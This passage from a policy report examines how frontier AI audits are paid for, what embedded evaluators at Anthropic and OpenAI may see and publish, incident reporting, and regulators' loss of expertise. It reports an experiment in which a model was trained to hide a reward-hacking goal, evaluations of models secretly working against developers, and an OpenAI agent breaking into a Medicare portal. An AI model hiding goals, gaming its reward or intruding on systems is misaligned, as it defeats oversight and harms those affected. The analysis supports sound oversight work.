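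Who pays for an audit matters even within a single audit firm. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply multinational companies, all conducted by one large firm. Its auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer of the goods did (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before. The gap between mixed-gender and all-male teams was about as large as the payment gap, with mixed-gender teams reporting 7% more violations.

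Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories don't explain these results. But nobody back-checked the audits, so we don't know how many violations the auditors missed in either case. The payment effect looks small next to the results from Gujarat. One plausible reason is that buyers usually decided who would pay, which left factories with less control over the auditor's future work than Gujarat's plants had.

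### Who pays AI evaluators now

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. This describes the field as a whole, so a government that wanted to rely on a particular evaluator, such as Apollo Research, should ask how much of its income comes from the companies it tests. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. Government institutes depend on public budgets, and commercial firms such as Booz Allen and Schellman depend on client fees.

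The evaluators' own rules rely heavily on disclosure. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The forum's eight founding members included METR but not Apollo Research. OpenAI's 2026 contracts with outside assessors also contain conflict-of-interest rules.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Some other professions go further and treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few clients for an auditor to meet these limits from frontier work alone. An auditor that worked for all six signatories of the Accord, charged them equally and had no other income would get 16.7% of its revenue from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. An auditor with a single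 $10 million frontier contract would need about $57 million of other income to meet the 15% limit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also serve smaller AI companies or sell other services. Selling other services is a reasonable answer only if the firm doesn't sell them to the companies it audits, as Enron's auditor did when it earned large consulting fees from Enron.

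Many people with the skills to audit a frontier company also used to work for one and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake they have. A recent employee could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor might then lead in name only while the subcontractor runs the audit, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. Signatures would help, but a government should also ask who did the work.

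### Five payment models for frontier AI

The table compares the main options. None of them removes all pressure on the auditor.

| Arrangement | Pressure the company can still apply | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company selects and pays | Hire someone else next time | Audit firms may compete on leniency or price |
| Company selects, auditor refuses payment | Withhold the next model, or choose a friendlier auditor | Donors must cover the cost |
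| Industry fund selects and pays | Threaten to leave the fund | The companies may influence its administrator together |
| Public body assigns, company pays a fixed fee | Lobby over the fee and the list of auditors | Needs a statute and enough qualified auditors |
| State selects and pays | Lobby the agency or its political superiors | Budgets can shrink, and auditors may try to please the agency |

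#### The company selects and pays

Letting companies hire their own auditors is the quickest arrangement to set up, and the Accord uses it. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further. Instead, the six companies are due to have hired their own auditors by then.

Companies could reduce the damage without any new law. A company could sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel because of a bad finding, pay the fee in advance and rule out renewal. The independent board committee, which is already due to receive the auditor's reports, could choose the auditor instead of the managers whose work the auditor will judge. These steps would weaken the link between a finding and the next fee, but the company would still make the initial choice of auditor.

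#### The auditor refuses payment

An auditor like METR, which doesn't charge the companies it evaluates, can still lose access to their models. Companies take part in these evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardize their access to future models. For a small research group, early access to the newest models may be worth more than a fee.

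Free audits are also hard to expand. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient. Such money can pay for pioneering work on a few models, but probably not for regular audits of every frontier company.

#### An industry fund selects and pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For the largest companies in 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

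The fund would stop a company from dismissing an auditor it disliked, but the company could still stop contributing. If six companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, much as an auditor serving all six would if it lost one as a client. A company might also argue that some of its spending wasn't for general-purpose AI. A statute that made contributions compulsory and defined which spending counts would fix both problems, and would also make the contributions close to a tax.

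The Gujarat experiment only partly supports this model. Its central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the audited companies finance the pool themselves.

#### A public body assigns the auditor

Random assignment by a regulator is the closest to the Gujarat system. The regulator would keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one for each company and set the fee, which the company would have to pay whatever the result. A random draw also limits political interference, because officials who control the list can't match a particular auditor with a company they want to help or punish.

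The draw would have to be separate for each speciality. Apollo Research works mainly on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a single draw could assign the wrong expert. Some fields have only two or three qualified candidates, so companies could often guess which one they would get. Officials would also find it harder to set a fair fee for a frontier audit than for a set of pollution samples, though they could publish rates for each type of work.

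Assignments should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. But familiarity can also cause problems, as the factory audits showed. A fixed term of about three years, followed by a compulsory change of auditor, seems a reasonable compromise.

#### The state selects and pays

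When a public agency selects and pays the auditor, the company controls neither the choice nor the fee. This arrangement best suits the most dangerous tests, since a public body should lead those anyway. A levy on AI companies could cover the cost without giving any of them a say in how the agency spends the money.

The auditor would then depend on the agency, and could face the same political pressure as the agency's own testers. For less dangerous work, such as checking whether a company followed its own safety policy, assigning auditors at a fixed fee offers much of the same protection and leaves fewer decisions to officials. Either arrangement needs back-checks, because an auditor with no reason to please the company may still save money by doing less work.

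#### Insurers and rival developers

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to consider having insurers pay auditors, because insurers lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. But that incentive ends at the policy's limit. An insurer that would owe at most $500 million has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a far worse one. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of ordinary failures than of catastrophic ones.

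According to Curi, Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. A competitor would have little reason to be lenient, but it would have good reasons to exaggerate faults and learn trade secrets.

### The EU's power to appoint experts

The EU has already legislated for a version of state-paid auditing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can itself evaluate a model. It can do so to judge whether a company complies, if the information the company has supplied isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint experts who are independent of AI providers to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code,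 and fine a company that refuses.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has appointed anyone to evaluate a model yet. The power to appoint evaluators is also meant for particular cases. Ordinarily, a company that follows the EU's code of practice still finds its own outside evaluator.

Even so, the Commission could use its experts for back-checks. In Gujarat, auditors knew that one reading in five would be rechecked. A company that thinks an official evaluation is very unlikely has little reason to worry about what one would find. The Commission could change that by announcing that its experts will re-examine a certain share of models each year, if it can find legal grounds for evaluating each one.

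### Reputation in a market with six large clients

Auditors can reply that selling a false pass would be foolish, because nobody would trust their next report. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work.

In the earlier calculation, losing its reputation is one more penalty that an auditor faces only if it is caught. At a 5% chance of detection, the reputation would have to be worth more than $200 million to outweigh $10 million in protected fees. Clients may also value a reputation for leniency more than one for accuracy.

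A companion article, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared the reports of 17 auditors in Gujarat under the old system with back-checks. Fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. But a few auditors were accurate and still found work. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties.

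Duflo and colleagues think relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. So reputation had some value, but it supported only a small market for accurate audits, and most of the audit market remained unreliable. That small market also depended on a well-informed regulator. Gujarat's regulator inspected plants itself, and its head said the regulator could tell good auditors from bad ones.

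The AI company with the strongest safeguards might hire an auditor known for being strict, to impress governments and customers. But the market has about six large clients, so one or two such companies would provide most of that auditor's income, and the auditor would find it hard to fail them. The companies with the weakest safeguards, which most need a strict auditor, would have the most reason to hire someone else. The companies also meet regularly under the Accord, so an auditor who embarrassed one could expect the others to hear about it.

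The public has few chances to learn which auditors are accurate, because the most serious errors may stay hidden for years. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may care more about their reputations in concentrated markets, but that in the United States even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without public oversight. Reputation can support honest auditing of frontier AI if someone regularly checks the auditors' results and publishes their accuracy, but without such checks it is a poor reason to let companies choose their own auditors.

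### Evaluators with ideological ties

An auditor can also be biased against the company. Curi reports that critics who object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism have singled out individuals at METR, among others. They fear that such an evaluator will exaggerate risks and lead a company to delay or restrict a model that is safe enough to sell.

Such ties don't show that any particular result was wrong, and the evaluators' ties to AI companies might push results in the opposite direction. But the concern is reasonable, because refusing company money leaves an evaluator more dependent on donors, and a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more willing to fund alarming results than reassuring ones. Most of the payment models above guard against leniency but do little to prevent a bias toward alarming results.

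The remedies are similar to those for commercial conflicts. Evaluators should name their large donors as well as their large clients, and any limit on income from one client should also apply to a single donor. If evaluators' pay depends on their accuracy, they should lose money for exaggerating dangers as well as for missing them. If a result is disputed, a regulator can ask a second evaluator with different funding to repeat the test. A written pass mark also leaves a biased evaluator less room for opinion.

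Excluding everyone connected with the movement would shrink a field that is already very small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety. Officials can check an auditor's income, shareholdings and past employers, but they have no reliable way to check beliefs. If they could remove auditors for their opinions, they could use that power to remove an auditor whose results they disliked.

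## Settling what the auditor may see and publish

Even an independent auditor can miss a danger if the company doesn't show it the right model, log or memo. It can also find a danger and have no right to tell anyone. The auditor's contract usually determines what it may see and disclose, so a government should read the contract before relying on a private audit.

### What an auditor can demand

Unless a statute provides otherwise, a private auditor has only the rights its contract gives it. It often won't know which records an AI company has. If the company refuses to hand over the records of a training run, the auditor can complain, mention the refusal in its report (if the contract allows that) or withdraw from the audit.

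Public inspectors can compel a company to cooperate. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access to a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American investigators can issue subpoenas, court-enforceable orders to produce documents or testify. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

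Government powers to inspect and subpoena have limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A subpoena works best when investigators already know roughly what to ask for, which an auditor working inside the company may learn sooner than they do.

A statute can give private auditors some of this force. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and to answer their questions. US securities rules forbid directors and officers of listed companies from misleading the accountants who audit their books. The White House Accord is voluntary and creates no such duties, so the auditors the six companies hire under it depend on what each company agrees to.

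### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first of their four AI Assurance Levels is a short check of a particular system, and the fourth is continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditor.

1. At level 1, the auditor spends a limited time on particular systems and relies heavily on what the company says and chooses to show.
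2. At level 2, the auditor sees much more non-public information, examines the organisation as well as its models, and checks important statements against other evidence. It still trusts the company not to falsify that evidence.
3. At level 3, the auditor has deeper and longer access, and accepts few important claims that it can't confirm for itself.
4. At level 4, the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is lying and must be able to detect it. Rival states might want this much confidence before they rely on a treaty about AI.

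When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, they treated level 1 as the best existing practice and level 2 as a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that nobody has fully developed.

Auditors usually work on the company's own computers, which the company could set up to show them a different model or a partial log. A pilot involving AVERI, the institute Brundage leads, tried to reduce this dependence by testing one of Google's smaller Gemini models in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The test ran only after both sides had approved it.

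MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the pilot's shortcomings. Some of Google's proprietary code remained in the enclave, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what was in it, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof. AVERI therefore had to trust Google on the point the enclave was meant to settle. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, so expense isn't what prevents better versions.

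### The search for a planted goal

A 2025 experiment shows what an auditor can lose by working only from outside. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not disclose. AI companies often train models using a second model that scores their answers. The hidden goal was to get high scores from that second model, including by exploiting its flaws. For example, the model had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it would add chocolate where it didn't belong.

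Four teams of researchers, who did not know what the goal was, then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not find it.

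One failure by one team doesn't prove that outside testing can't find a hidden goal. The experiment may also overstate the value of inside access. The researchers planted the goal partly by training the model on documents that described the scorer's flaws, so a team with the training data could find the explanation stated almost outright. If a model acquired a goal by accident, its training data might contain no such evidence.

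Even so, the result agrees with what Goyal and colleagues found on much simpler models, where inside access helped most when the evidence might be deceptive. A government shouldn't treat a clean result from an outside-only test as good evidence that a model has no hidden aims. The experiment also suggests that a contract should mention training data, because an auditor with the weights but no data would have lost one of the most useful places to look.

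The timing of access matters too. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a test just before release can't prevent harm done during that time. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo does external testing and wants more of it, but its argument about timing is sound.

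### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company also works with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

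OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). The table shows what the main agreements cover. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
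|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up the company's own research | Employee-like access to internal information |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models' behaviour, alignment and safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
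| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Problems that show up inside models during training | The models' internal activity |

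The teams are small. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted six people from METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a team of six, who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans to follow with a fuller assessment in 2027.

#### Redaction and publication

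Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero, but it can redact the evidence for them. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

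OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is similar. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it couldn't assess.

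Transluce accepted a further restriction. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The public can't test these models and will learn nothing about them from Transluce. The unredacted findings will at least go to a body with authority, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

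Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may be very useful, but a government shouldn't count it as an audit.

#### Conversations with staff

Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees. Apollo may also talk to OpenAI staff, but can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

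A rule like this has some merit, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and the company can later be held to a formal confirmation. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If no log records it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that it couldn't settle a question about monitoring, which readers might take for a minor technical gap.

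#### Conflicts, cooling-off periods and disputes

Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture will be awkward to judge by that standard because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Goodfire's case is complicated by takeover interest from OpenAI, which, according to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down.

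OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop an evaluator from taking a job at the company for some time after the assessment. Anyone relying on such a clause should check how long the period lasts and whether it also applies to people who leave the company to become its evaluators. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. That screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it also lets the company reject a critic.

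If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. Every step stays within OpenAI and its foundation. An agreement would protect the auditor better if an outside arbitrator or a public agency could settle such disputes, at least over whether a redaction was justified.

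### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

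Those two limits make each other worse. An assessor who can't read ordinary conversations has to rely on what employees volunteer, and employees with awkward information are less likely to volunteer it if their employer will know about the meeting in advance.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a formal process to get statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

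Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and notes that they are voluntary, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are easier to meet than the pledge because the Accord doesn't specify an auditor's access. But the subjects announced for the four assessments are alignment, monitoring and safeguards during training and internal use. The Accord also lists biological and chemical risks, so OpenAI would need further assessments to cover the whole list.

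On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Nightingale's researchers agreed that Apollo might not reach a definitive finding. This is bad news about the pilot, but it also shows the value of the clause that lets Apollo describe its limits. Without that clause, the public might have read an inconclusive report in the spring and assumed that the question was hard.

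METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2 of the four assurance levels. The OpenAI pilots look more like ambitious versions of level 1, because OpenAI still decides which models, tests and people most of the assessors see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. OpenAI had not named the organisation when Nolan wrote about the case on 5 October. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for six days for that investigation. This connection isn't evidence that either group received the confidential information.

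None of the three had told their side publicly by then, but others objected on their behalf. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treated the dismissals as a sign of what is wrong with self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). But at least some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect, and nobody has shown that it related to a concealed incident.

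The law probably gives the researchers little protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he withheld judgement on the dismissals.

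An OpenAI engineer who found evidence of a serious crime could lawfully take it to the attorney general, but might be fired for taking it to the auditor responsible for finding such evidence. Protecting disclosures to any safety organisation would be too broad, because anyone can call themselves one. A narrower rule could protect employees who give relevant information, through a channel secure enough for trade secrets, to an auditor that the company or the state has formally appointed.

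### Conclusions that rest on secret evidence

Auditors with deep access can correct what a company tells the public. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speed-up of its research from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

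Outsiders could not have learned this without METR, but they can't check most of its reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had reported only that it agreed with the conclusion, readers couldn't have judged how much these faults mattered.

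Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, calls turning private facts into public verdicts "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The practice lets the public benefit from facts that a company would never publish. But the public then has to rely mostly on the auditor's reputation, which is a weak safeguard in a market with six large clients.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to simply verify, so outside scientists need the evidence to form their own views. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators and help companies learn safety methods from one another.

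Anthropic has a serious reply, which is that its redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want an auditor to publish information that would speed it up. The disagreement is about whether scientists can check a conclusion without the details a competitor would need to copy the work. They often can when the auditor is testing whether safeguards hold, because it can publish the success rate and leave out the method of attack. When the evidence is about how a company speeds up its research, the details scientists need overlap much more with those a competitor would need. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to make some redactions.

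Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators, too, may need to keep secrets, because showing their test questions to the developer could be a problem. A regulator should be able to see the questions even when the developer can't.

#### Publishing what the company refused

A partial remedy is to let the auditor publish a list of what it asked for and didn't get. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. METR's table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss serves a similar purpose. These disclosures reveal little about the company's trade secrets, and they make a refusal visible to customers, journalists and legislators.

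They don't reveal what the missing evidence contained, though. Readers may see "declined" beside a request for monitoring records and not know whether the records were embarrassing or irrelevant. Shlegeris asks whether an assessor should give a bad score to a company that refuses access. Without that penalty, a company with something to hide does better by refusing, but people who know the company from inside may dismiss a bad score as uninformed. For example, AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

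The auditor could avoid some of this by publishing its best estimate of the risk and a separate grade for the access it had. A government could then refuse to rely on any audit below a certain access grade, however favourable the estimate.

The state can also require a fuller audit report than the one the public sees. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each removal. The same rule would suit frontier AI. Officials could compare the two versions and object if a redaction hid a bad result instead of a trade secret. The company would no longer be the only judge of its redactions, though officials would need secure storage and staff who could understand the evidence.

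### When an auditor should tell the government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay mattered regardless of the damage, because the portal's operators couldn't look for stolen data or close the hole until they knew about it.

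Embedded evaluators read the kinds of logs in which a breach like this one would appear. If an evaluator had found the breach in July, a contract that treats all non-public information as confidential might have stopped them from telling Australia, and perhaps anyone outside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that an outside auditor knew about the breach and kept quiet.

Existing laws put the duty to report on the developer. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in with minor effects might not qualify. These reports also go to state officials, who might have no duty to pass them on to another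 country.

Financial auditing has a better model. Under a 1995 US law, an accountant who finds that a listed company has probably broken the law must make sure that the company's audit committee knows. If the offence is serious and managers don't correct it, the accountant must report to the whole board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't show the accountant that it has done so, the accountant must send its own report to the commission within another day, whether or not it resigns.

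An AI version could work similarly. An evaluator who found that a model had entered someone else's system without permission would tell the company at once. The company would have, say, three days to notify the victim and a named public agency, and to show the evaluator that it had. If it didn't, the evaluator would have to inform the agency, which could alert a foreign government where necessary. The statute should override any confidentiality clause and cover evidence of an imminent severe danger as well as completed incidents. It shouldn't cover every odd result in a test environment, because the agency would then receive more reports than it could read.

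Companies would object that they can't be open with evaluators who might report them. Some would indeed show evaluators less if evaluators had a duty to report, so that duty has to come with a legal right of access. Otherwise, a company in a voluntary audit could avoid being reported by refusing access. Until a legislature passes both, a government can choose to rely only on the work of evaluators who are free to report serious incidents.

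## Keeping enough public expertise to check the work

An evaluator who reports a serious incident to a public agency needs someone there who can understand the report. Agencies usually delegate because they are short of such people, and delegation can make that shortage worse.

### How an agency loses the ability to check

Suppose an agency employs 20 people to test AI models for cyber risks, and more models arrive than they can test. The agency hires a private evaluator to do half the tests. The evaluator's staff now get much of the practice on the newest models, while the agency's testers spend more time managing the contract. Some of the best testers leave, often for the evaluator, which pays more. A budget official then asks why the agency needs its own testers when a contractor does the testing, and the vacancies go unfilled.

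A few years later, the agency's remaining staff can still read a report, but they can't tell whether the evaluator chose easy tasks or stopped too early. Nobody at the agency knows what a good test of the latest models would look like, so they ask the evaluator to help write its own next contract. Ending that contract would leave the agency with no testing at all. To resume testing itself, it would have to recruit people at salaries it couldn't afford before, wait for their security clearances, buy computing power and rebuild the tests, while the models kept changing.

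Each of these decisions seemed reasonable at the time, so the agency can lose its expertise without anyone deciding to. US procurement policy requires agencies to stay in control of any "critical function", but an agency without experts may not notice that it has lost control.

The order in which a government builds expertise and delegates work also matters. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and medical products, public bodies first learned from long access to companies' information. That helped them write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. If a government delegates frontier testing from the start, its own staff miss those years of learning what to look for.

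### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work.

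US law lets the FAA authorise private individuals and companies to certify on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly. Since 2009 it has instead authorised a unit of the company, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing manages and pays the employees in this unit, who decide whether designs meet federal rules. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office that supervised it had roughly 45 staff.

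To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer writes a set of plans, each setting out how it will show that one part of the design complies with regulations. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 plans for the 737 MAX (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Some growth is normal, because the FAA tends to keep plans that look new or risky and delegate them once its engineers are satisfied. But this works only if the engineers know which parts are new or risky.

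#### What the regulators did not know

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS was a modest addition to an existing system and would act only in rare conditions. The original version could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and raised that limit to 2.5 degrees.

The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. That same year, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

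In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session and did not report it to the agency.

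#### What the investigations concluded

In September 2020, the committee's majority staff published a report that blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They also concluded that the delegation scheme contained inherent conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The report described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical specialists.

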